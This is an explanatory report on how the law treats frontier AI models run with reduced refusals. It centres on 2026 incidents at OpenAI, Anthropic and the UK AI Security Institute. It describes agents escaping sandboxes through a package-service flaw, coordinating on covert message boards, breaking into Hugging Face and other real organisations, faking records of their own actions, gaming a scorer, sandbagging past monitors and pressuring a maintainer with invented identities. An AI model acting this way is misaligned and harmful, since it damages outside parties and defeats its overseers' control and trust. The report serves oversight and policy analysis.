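# Regulating Frontier AI Models Run with Reduced Refusals

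## What a reduced-refusal configuration is and why it exists

A reduced-refusal configuration is a way of running an AI model so that it declines fewer dangerous requests than the version ordinary customers get. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, use these configurations to measure how well a model can hack, to do internal research and to serve vetted customers whose legitimate work the normal refusals would block. In July 2026, OpenAI was running models this way in a hacking test when they escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most legal duties begin when a developer releases a model to customers, so the law covers these configurations partly, unclearly or not at all. A rule that covered them could require developers to keep a model's actions within a defined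 environment with stated protections (a containment requirement) and specify the fact or event that starts a duty to inform an authority (a reporting trigger).

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The same weights can be run in many ways, so a model's name is a poor guide to which requests it will refuse. A configuration is the weights together with the instructions, tools, filters, monitoring and permissions used when running them. The release configuration is the one ordinary customers get, with all its safeguards on. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July incident, was also a commercial product, but the copies in the test ran without filters and with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

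### The layers of safeguards

After a model has learned from large amounts of text, the developer trains it further to decline certain requests, and this tendency becomes part of the model's weights. A helpful-only model is a version that the developer instead trained to comply with any request, including harmful ones.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), an announcement about the company's Daybreak programme for cyber defenders, reports how often different model configurations completed a set of advanced hacking requests, such as building chains of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% in its release configuration and 2.0% with the system-level filters removed. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained further to refuse less, completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for the previous cyber model. For these requests, almost all the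 refusals came from the model's weights rather than the filters. However, OpenAI ran the test itself on requests it chose, and the results don't show how much the filters matter for milder requests, which the model might have helped with if a filter hadn't stopped it.

Trained refusals also fail against some jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests. GPT-6 Astra, the stronger model that followed it, refused 91.5%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

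Classifiers are separate models that catch what the main model's training misses, by screening requests or outputs and blocking dangerous ones. In Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a flagged request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to TechSpot. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that these safeguards are triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and that some of the requests they catch are harmless. Without classifiers, the model's training alone determines how it responds. A developer can turn classifiers off or back on in a moment, whereas retraining the model produces a second set of weights that somebody has to store and guard.

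The system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's request) and the harness (software that gives the model instructions, memory and tools so that it can act as an agent) steer a model without blocking anything. Their effect can be very large. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during a hacking evaluation. It compared the instructions and harness of Codex, its coding product, with the short generic prompts it gives research models. In preliminary experiments, the Codex setup could cut the attacks to less than 1% of their baseline rate. This layer is also the easiest to remove, because anyone with access to the configuration can rewrite a prompt.

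Monitors track what a model does. In Codex, OpenAI's auto-review mode sends any action needing elevated permissions to a second model. If the action looks risky, the second model blocks it or asks the user. OpenAI ran auto-review over a sample of the agents' runs from July and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. Other monitors read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Removing a monitor that only observes doesn't change the model's answers, but people may not learn of a bad action in time to stop it. Monitors also miss some bad behavior. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations undetected and sometimes get sabotage past the internal monitors.

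Tool and network permissions determine what a model's actions can reach. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep those actions away from other systems and the internet. OpenAI's research sandboxes gave agents a command line, a browser and a way to install software packages, while separate controls limited network access more or less strictly depending on the work. A model with no tools can only write text for a person to act on, but the same model with a command line and an open network can carry out an attack itself.

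### Five uses

The first use is capability elicitation, which is testing to find the most a model can do rather than what it does by default. OpenAI (2026) gave this reason when it disclosed the July incident, explaining that it estimates a model's maximum hacking ability by running the evaluation without the classifiers that protect its products.

A constructed example shows why testers need to do this. Suppose that a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and that its developer treats any score above 50% as dangerous. In the release configuration the model refuses 80% of the tasks. If the refusals fall evenly on the tasks it could solve and those it could not, the score is

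0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, or 12%,

and the model passes as safe. The assumption of evenness does not matter much. The model attempts only 20 tasks in every 100, so it could not score above 20% even if it solved every one of them. A model that refuses a share *r* of the tasks can never score above 1 − *r*, and once it refuses half of them, no degree of skill will take it over this threshold. The 60% ability is still in the weights all the while, for anyone who finds a jailbreak or steals the weights and retrains them.

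Refusals are not the only thing that can hide a model's ability. ExploitGym, the benchmark in the July test, consists of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes the benchmark's creators, who reported that Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6 and frequently stopped early because it judged the target impossible to exploit. Testers therefore also raise the amount of reasoning they allow. Some of the agents in OpenAI's July evaluations had far larger reasoning budgets than any of its products.

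The elicitation argument justifies switching off refusals and blocking classifiers because they lower the score. It does not justify switching off monitors that only record, since these don't affect the score. OpenAI itself ran ExploitGym on GPT-5.6-Cyber in isolated environments under strict monitoring, and it later tested Astra with safeguards in what it called observation-only mode. A score without safeguards also doesn't measure how much help a customer could extract from the released product, so testers have to attack the release configuration as well.

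The second use is in research prototypes. The model that did most of the damage in July was one. OpenAI described it as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, trained for persistence and for collaboration among many agents, used by a small number of staff and never intended for the public. Research workloads at OpenAI often lack both the classifiers and the safety training of released models, so a prototype may never have either.

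Companies also use models for their own coding and research. Internal use means any use of a model inside the company that developed it, whether or not the model is ever released. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, write that frontier companies often use helpful-only models for such work because the company controls the environment and the users are employees. The same models may get permissions that no customer would receive, such as write access to experimental code or the ability to launch training runs. Companies can still monitor internal use. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1 and caught the model doing things such as working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

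Trusted access, the fourth use, means giving vetted customers or testers a configuration with fewer restrictions than the public one. The clearest example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Claude Fable 5.1 and differs only in its safeguards, according to a company statement quoted in Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Anyone can buy Fable. Mythos 5.1 had more permissive safeguards for cybersecurity and life-science work, and at its launch in September 2026 Anthropic offered it only to certain approved US organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

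OpenAI divides access more finely. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it limited the model to defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws and blocked it from creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the advanced features first. By the end of November, according to its Daybreak help page, OpenAI offered reduced refusals on Astra only within organisations approved for Daybreak Red, the programme's upper tier. GPT-6 Cyber, its newest cyber model, required a separate approval as well. Even with approval, reduced refusals stay off until someone turns them on for a particular request, so a customer can switch the same model between configurations from one request to the next.

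The fifth use is testing by governments and other outsiders, who face the same measurement problem as the developer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran hacking tests with the developers' cyber classifiers disabled and internet access on, according to Digital Trends' *AI agents are already breaking the rules in cyber tests*. The internet access widened what the models could reach and had nothing to do with refusals.

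### What refusals cost defenders

The release configuration hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack. Its staff had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, and they first tried commercial frontier models. This meant submitting large volumes of real attack commands, which the providers' guardrails blocked. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and run), on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems.

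Willison thinks that restrictions of this kind may make people less safe, since attackers can use open-weight models and train away any refusals they have. Hugging Face concluded more narrowly that defenders should have a capable model of their own ready before an attack, and that the episode was no argument against safety measures on hosted models. Hugging Face's reading fits the facts better. A filter that sees only the text of a request can't identify the sender, and attackers and defenders may submit the same attack logs. Trusted access addresses this by checking customers in advance. Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of OpenAI's programme, removes the system-level filters from GPT-5.6 Sol and lists incident response among its purposes. But trusted access helps only those who have already applied, and Hugging Face was admitted to the programme after the attack. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI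 opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a report that some security researchers still consider the limits on Daybreak Blue a handicap against attackers with unrestricted models.

### Refusals, capability and permissions

Reducing a model's refusals does not in itself make it more capable. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed about sixty times as many advanced requests as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it scored lower on one of OpenAI's tests of finding and reporting software flaws. OpenAI rated both models "High" for cyber capability, below its top level, "Critical". Astra reached Critical while refusing more jailbreaks than its predecessor. A model's permissions are separate from both its refusals and its capability. A customer can give an ordinary coding agent full control of a computer, and a helpful-only model can run in a chat window with no tools.

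Refusing a task is also different from staying within its limits. In July, the models attacked Hugging Face to find answers to the test, although nobody had asked them to. A boundary crossing occurs when a model acts on systems or networks it was not authorised to use, whether or not harm follows. This can happen during a task the model had no reason to refuse. OpenAI later set up decoy targets around the hardest ExploitGym tasks and ran both models without cyber safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The result is encouraging about Astra, though it comes from the developer's own simulation.

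The danger comes from combining high capability, few refusals and a way to reach other systems. A weak model cannot break into a well-defended company even if it never refuses, and a strong model without tools needs a person to act for it. When all three factors are present, the main remaining obstacle is the quality of the sandbox, and a very capable model may widen the narrow permissions its developer gave it. In the July evaluations, the models had no direct internet access but obtained it by exploiting an unknown flaw in the service that supplied their software packages.

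## What happened when such configurations were tested in 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI models in hacking tests attacked real systems unrelated to the tests. This happened at OpenAI, in an environment that an outside company ran for Anthropic, and at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). All three testers had switched off classifiers to measure how well the models could hack. OpenAI had tried to block internet access, Anthropic wrongly thought its models had none, and AISI had allowed it on purpose.

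### Early signs at OpenAI

Agents in OpenAI's research sandboxes could install software packages through an internal service. Many separate runs used the same login details for this service, so an agent could leave files there for others to find. OpenAI dates the first such file to April 20.

On May 8, during an ordinary training run, an agent tried to break out of its sandbox. It had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents, but it could not open them because the sandbox blocked the internet. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent attacked the package service to get online, but failed. On May 12, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note on the service asking others to upload it. The next day, another agent needed the same file and used the controlled internet access OpenAI had given it to search Hugging Face with a stranger's login token, which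 it had found exposed online. It was allowed to browse but not to use someone else's account, so it crossed a boundary two months before the July intrusion, in a task unrelated to hacking.

Other agents found the notes and added their own, until the service became a message board. By May 26, agents were reaching the internet through a flaw in the service. The same day, agents in other research used exposed Hugging Face tokens to create a repository on the site and set up a relay to other websites. An OpenAI team noticed some of the forbidden internet access at about that time. OpenAI has no evidence linking the May 26 Hugging Face activity to the July intrusion, and it has not said which safeguards applied in the May runs.

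Similar behavior appeared in the hacking tests. On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to the test and found the message board. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. On July 4, the agents' heavy traffic knocked the service out, and the resulting investigation uncovered the takeover. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the routes it knew about and reported the flaw to the software's maker. It resumed hacking tests on July 7, when, by its own account, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the message board was.

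### The intrusion of July 11–13

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, produced the main outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. When the tests resumed, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, each meant to work alone. Early on July 8, agents reached the internet again, through a different flaw in the rebuilt service. That evening, an agent with an unsolvable task started a new message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually took part, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. One agent with a large remaining budget handed out work to hundreds of others.

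On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them to the board. Early on July 11, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose private data, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. That afternoon they ran their own commands on the company's servers for the first time. According to OpenAI, they gained administrator-level access across several groups of servers less than 13 hours later. The agents ran code on 41 production servers, took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

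About 700 agents joined the attack. METR counted 533 agents as active on the board when the attack began, and over 90% of them took part. Many stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on the internal prototype, which OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The prototype developed the main line of attack. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent repeated the prototype's method against a different Hugging Face server, and others read or copied small amounts of private data. Neither model was helpful-only, but both ran without the classifiers, system prompts and automatic review that protect OpenAI's products.

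It is unclear how OpenAI reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals. OpenAI described both models as having "reduced cyber refusals", while METR mentions only that GPT-5.6 Sol's classifiers were off. In OpenAI's Daybreak figures, removing the filters barely changed how often GPT-5.6 Sol completed advanced hacking requests. Either OpenAI changed something else, or the ExploitGym tasks did not provoke refusals in the first place.

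The two accounts also differ on the motive. In its first disclosure, OpenAI wrote that the models were looking for the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the secret code that each task required as proof of success. But their instructions told them to use one specified flaw in the target software, and they assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code obtained another way. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer and searched Hugging Face for clues. OpenAI did not check the transcripts in this way, so the agents could have had perfect scores by submitting the codes.

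In some transcripts, agents reasoned that the attack was unethical and outside their task, then joined it to help the group. In about 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed, agents also faked records of their own actions. The faked records METR found were small trials, and the reasoning it saw was about deceiving the scorer rather than human reviewers, but METR could not rule out better-hidden cases.

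### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face published its account of the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

On July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity around the package service. By then, agents had moved on to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and less than three hours after the alert they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some agents active that day were running another internal model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, and regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day. On July 20, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the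 attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face of the connection and disclosed the incident publicly on July 21, which was 24 days after the first alert about the message board. By July 23, OpenAI had shut down most work with the prototype's model family.

METR's investigation had important limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which contained the agents' unedited reasoning. METR took no payment but used free computing credits worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could redact non-public information, though METR stated that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and it made mistakes that they did not catch for some time. They could not run the prototype themselves, a form of access that METR considers necessary for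 a thorough inquiry, according to The Decoder. The agreed questions did not cover how the behavior arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and the evidence on both subjects comes only from OpenAI.

### Three intrusions in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April. All three involved an environment belonging to Irregular, a company that builds and runs such tests.

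The models ran without the classifiers and misuse monitoring that protect Anthropic's products, but they kept their safety training and were not helpful-only. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In each run, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but carried on.

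Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had written in its reasoning that the upload would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, which it took as a sign of staging.

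An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped by itself once it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. That view is fair for most of what happened, since a model told it is in a simulation has some reason to treat its targets as fictional. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after recognising a real system. In two of its four runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic found the incidents on July 24 and notified the affected organisations on July 27. Neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

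### The UK institute's tests

AISI discovered its own incident on July 28. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted hacking challenges on simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. A human maintainer rejected the change. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents reused its accounts. AISI has found no resulting harm. It noticed the activity because its general security monitoring flagged an unusual data transfer. It terminated all the runs within an hour of the alert,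 though the behavior had begun on July 25.

AISI had left the internet open so that these agents could download tools and work as a human attacker would, and none of them escaped a sandbox. The Mythos 5 agents ran with classifiers disabled, but AISI's public summary does not specify whether they otherwise refused as much as the version that approved customers could use. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but it did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task look impossible by legitimate means.

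A week earlier, AISI had published results on cheating, which it defines as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to achieve the task's goal. Every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time in its hacking evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When asked afterwards, the models often did not admit to cheating.

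AISI later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack against targets outside its task, without being asked to. Such an attack reaches its victim through software the victim depends on. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

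These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own. When it launched Astra, OpenAI reported a test of whether models go beyond the intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. The decoy test around the hardest ExploitGym tasks gave a similar result. Astra therefore appears much safer than Sol in OpenAI's tests but more dangerous in AISI's test. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security company Socket, points out that OpenAI described such attacks in Astra's system card (the safety document published with a model) but left them out of the launch announcement.

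Both sets of results may be accurate. OpenAI based its launch test on lessons from the July incident, and a developer that works to prevent a known failure can expect its next model to do well on a test resembling that failure. The AISI result is better evidence of how Astra behaves in situations OpenAI did not design. It also shows that a score of zero on one test does not prove that a model will stay within its limits elsewhere.

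The table sets out the configuration in each case.

| Test | Models | Safeguards | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training runs, May | Not specified | Not specified | Blocked in some runs, controlled access in others |
| OpenAI, ExploitGym, July | Internal prototype | Not helpful-only; no production classifiers, system prompt or automatic review | No direct access; package service only |
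| OpenAI, ExploitGym, July | GPT-5.6 Sol | As above; any further reduction in refusals not specified | No direct access; package service only |
| Anthropic, from April | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, internal research model | Safety training kept; no classifiers or misuse monitoring | Open by mistake |
| AISI, July | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and five others | Cyber classifiers off; other refusal settings not specified | Open on purpose |
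| AISI, later simulation | Pre-release GPT-6 Astra, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber classifiers off for Astra | Simulated targets |

### Missing safeguards

Anthropic states that the protections on its released models would have blocked this behavior, and OpenAI reports that its production filters would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. METR thought the classifiers would likely have blocked many of the attackers' actions but did not investigate this. These claims are plausible but don't help a tester much, because the filters would also have blocked the hacking test.

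OpenAI measured how a model's instructions, rather than its filters, affect how often it attacks systems outside its task. The production ChatGPT harness and system prompt could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100, much as the Codex setup did. OpenAI ran the tests itself, describes the Codex experiments as preliminary, and doesn't name the model behind either figure.

If the result holds, much of the danger came from running the models with short, generic prompts that did not tell them to stay within bounds. The production setup still might not have prevented the attack. If the reduction had applied evenly to the 1,200 agents on the message board, about 12 would have remained, and it took only one to start the board. However, the first agents drew in the others, so a smaller group might have attracted far fewer followers. OpenAI measured the rate agent by agent, so it cannot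 show how a crowd of agents would have behaved.

The tests also lacked the system OpenAI now uses to monitor models' reasoning, which it estimates would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI did receive alerts before the breach. The staff who responded on June 27 let the test continue, and those who responded on July 5 repaired the service and allowed testing to resume two days later. Better monitoring might have helped them understand what was happening, but someone still had to decide that the behavior was serious enough to stop the tests.

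### Trained tendencies

OpenAI's review of past training runs partly explains why the models attempted the attacks at all, which the removal of safeguards does not explain. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp but had no tool for doing so. It took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents increased during one of the training runs that produced the prototype.

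OpenAI had trained the prototype for persistence and collaboration, and part of its training took place while the first message board was running. METR's figure of 95% does not by itself show that the prototype was far more prone to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol, because neither account discloses how many agents OpenAI launched with each model.

Impossible tasks brought the tendency out. No model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

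(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. Longer reasoning budgets also made agents more likely to join the board. OpenAI concludes from all this that the incident was an outlier, caused by a chance combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. But agents had been responding to impossible tasks in similar ways since May, in different kinds of work, and AISI's agents did so in July on a different test. AISI also saw the behavior in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

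The AISI runs allow a rough comparison of models with their cyber classifiers off. Mythos 5 crossed the line in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The other five models crossed it in none of their 44 runs. These numbers are small, and the runs were not independent, because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind. Still, the results suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal even when testers remove the same layer of protection.

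### Weak isolation

Isolation determined whether a model's misbehavior could affect anyone outside the test. At OpenAI, thousands of agents shared an internet-connected service with serious flaws. Agents took over the service in June and got through the rebuilt version the day after testing resumed. In the Anthropic and AISI cases, the models had no barrier to overcome. Those who limited the damage had no part in the tests: Hugging Face's security staff, the software registry that automatically removed the malicious package, and the maintainer who rejected the malicious code.

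Of the three causes, weak isolation most directly explains the harm to outsiders. If the testers had kept the agents off the internet, the same models would still have cheated, but only inside the test. For Anthropic and AISI, closing an open connection would have stopped these particular attacks, so trained tendencies matter less in those cases. At OpenAI, the isolation failed partly because the models were persistent and skilled enough to find previously unknown flaws and get out, so a barrier that contains one model may not contain a later one.

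The reduction in refusals was probably the least important factor. The models in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents were not helpful-only, and OpenAI's largest measured improvement came from a different prompt and harness. The May training runs also support this. A classifier that screened requests for hacking would not have flagged a spreadsheet or a missing protein file, but one that screened the agent's actions might have caught the attack on the package service.

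## Why legal duties usually begin at release to customers

Most AI laws follow the pattern of product-safety law. A company develops a product in private, and its main duties begin when it sells the product, because that is when strangers first encounter it. Senator Josh Hawley said of AI agents at a hearing in September 2026, "At the end of the day, they're a product," according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

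Kwon and Casper trace three assumptions in AI law to this tradition: that development and deployment happen at different times, that the risk comes from use outside the company, and that duties should begin when a product enters the market. These assumptions fit the July intrusion badly, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell, and the victim was not one of its users.

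Legal duties can begin before a product is sold. As Kwon and Casper point out, drug companies must submit trial plans and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. These duties start with the trial because it exposes people to a drug that isn't yet on the market. By the same logic, duties for a hacking test would start once the test could affect outsiders.

Critics warned about the risks of unreleased models before 2026. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article about the first wave of AI policy, warned that a dangerous model would still exist inside the company if its developer decided not to release it, and that someone could then steal it or release it by accident. Stix, Pistillo, Sastry and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, examined internal deployment as a problem of its own. They noted that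 researchers understand internally deployed systems least of all, and that other experts had called internal deployment a potential legal loophole, though they thought some existing frameworks could in theory cover it. In July, the agents reached Hugging Face over the network from OpenAI's own test environment, without anyone stealing or releasing a model.

### What counts as deployment

The legal definition of "deploy" often determines when duties start. California and New York define it as making a model available to a third party, so developers must publish a transparency report only at release. Both states also impose some confidential duties on internal use.

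The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, defines deployment similarly. It excludes access that a developer gives a third party mainly to develop or evaluate the model. The AISI tests in July would therefore probably not have counted as deployment, even though the models had open internet access. Trusted access would count when customers use the model for their own work.

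Research exemptions can also delay the start of legal duties. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that the exemption shouldn't cover a company using AI to speed up its commercial development, but the boundary is untested. Capability elicitation is hard to classify because it is research into what a model can do but also helps a company decide whether to sell it.

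Some laws also let companies set their own risk thresholds or leave key terms undefined. The California and New York laws refer to models used "extensively" inside a company but don't define how much use that means. Kwon and Casper call the combined problem a gap in scope, because a company may have no legal duties for an internal model, or may be able to argue that it has none.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

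U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

It defines developers broadly, as anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Taking steps to start a training run is enough to count as a developer. Every covered developer would have to join the programme and hand over materials on request, including code, training data and weights. A separate provision bans anyone who has not met these duties from deploying an advanced system. Deploying means releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to the system "outside the custody of the developer".

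If the bill had been law in July and OpenAI's prototype was above the computing threshold, OpenAI would have been a covered developer, provided that internal research counts as use in commerce. Kwon and Casper consider that point arguable. OpenAI would have had to join the programme and hand over the prototype's weights if the department asked. But running the prototype on its own machines would not have been deployment, so the ban could not have stopped the test.

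The text of the U.S. Senate bill doesn't fully support Kwon and Casper's conclusion that it has no enforcement mechanism for systems used only inside a company. The bill sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for violating either the duty to participate or the ban on deployment. The ban applies to the developer rather than to a particular model, because nobody may deploy an advanced system unless "that person" is meeting the duty to participate. Read literally, this means a company that refused to hand over materials on an internal model could not release any of its other advanced models. That would be a serious threat to a company that depends on sales, but not to one with nothing to sell. The department would also have to know that the internal model existed before it could request the materials.

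A bigger weakness is that the bill requires little beyond participation. The programme would test a system, report the risks it found and recommend containment protocols, but the developer could ignore the recommendations and still deploy. The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". This describes the July attack well, but the bill creates no duty to prevent or report such an event.

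Hawley and Blumenthal cited "rogue AI agent swarms" when they pressed for a vote on the bill in September 2026, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The bill's testing programme might have revealed the tendencies of OpenAI's prototype in advance, but the bill would not have required OpenAI to contain it.

### Systems that keep changing

Even when a law covers a model, it often requires an assessment at only one point, such as just before release. This suits a product that stays the same after the sale. Customers build on a particular version and need it to stay compatible, which pushes companies towards separate, stable releases.

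Companies face less pressure to keep a model stable when they use it internally. Staff can retrain it on the company's own code, connect it to other systems or copy it into several variants. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and adjusts every day in February. By March its abilities may be very different, even though the company considered each change too small to report. A model can also move gradually from experiments into everyday work, with no single moment that counts as deployment.

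Reduced-refusal configurations widen this gap because a developer can switch off classifiers without retraining the model. The FRONTIER Act would require a new transparency report when a developer deploys a model with a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how the model is deployed. Deployment means giving third parties access, so turning off filters for an internal test would not qualify, and neither would connecting the tested agents to the internet. The Commerce Department would write more detailed criteria, but they would have to fit this definition.

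Lawmakers have tried to deal with changing systems by requiring regular reviews or a new assessment after a material change. Kwon and Casper find problems with both. Regular reviews can fall behind, and the company usually decides which changes are material. In July, the attack ended less than a week after OpenAI's hacking tests restarted, so a quarterly summary could easily have arrived weeks too late.

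### The case for waiting until release

Kwon and Casper give three reasons why these gaps persist: competition, the difficulty of separating research from operational use, and the protection of trade secrets. Competition gives companies a motive to resist change because isolating a development network and controlling access to models cost money and slow work. The first company to build powerful internal systems may also gain a growing advantage. Competition explains the companies' behavior but doesn't justify it. The other two reasons have more merit and form part of a reasonable case for regulating at release.

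One argument for starting legal duties at release is that far more people can then misuse the model, including criminals who want help with an attack. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the prototype. Release is therefore a sensible point to impose the heaviest duties for this kind of misuse. But the number of users matters much less when agents attack outside systems on their own. A single running agent can harm someone who has never used the model, as Mythos 5's malicious package showed.

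The known harm from the 2026 attacks was still far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The difference in exposure therefore justifies lighter duties before release, but not a complete exemption.

Freedom to do research is a stronger argument. A burdensome rule could lead testers to test less or to leave the refusals on. Kwon and Casper write that a narrow research exemption burdens legitimate experiments, while a broad one creates a loophole.

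However, a duty to contain a model need not restrict what researchers ask it to do. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6-Cyber in isolation, which suggests that at least some of this work can be done that way. But AISI's tests would have been less realistic without access to the open internet. A containment rule would therefore hinder some research, and lawmakers would have to weigh that against the risk to people outside the test.

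An unreleased model can reveal a company's plans, and a report to a regulator might reach competitors through a leak, a security breach or a public-records law. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to keep these reports confidential, but it has little bearing on whether a company should secure its test environment.

METR's investigation also suggests that outsiders can examine an unreleased model's behavior without exposing many secrets, because OpenAI's redactions did little to weaken the investigation. But OpenAI agreed to the review voluntarily, and a company under a legal order might redact more.

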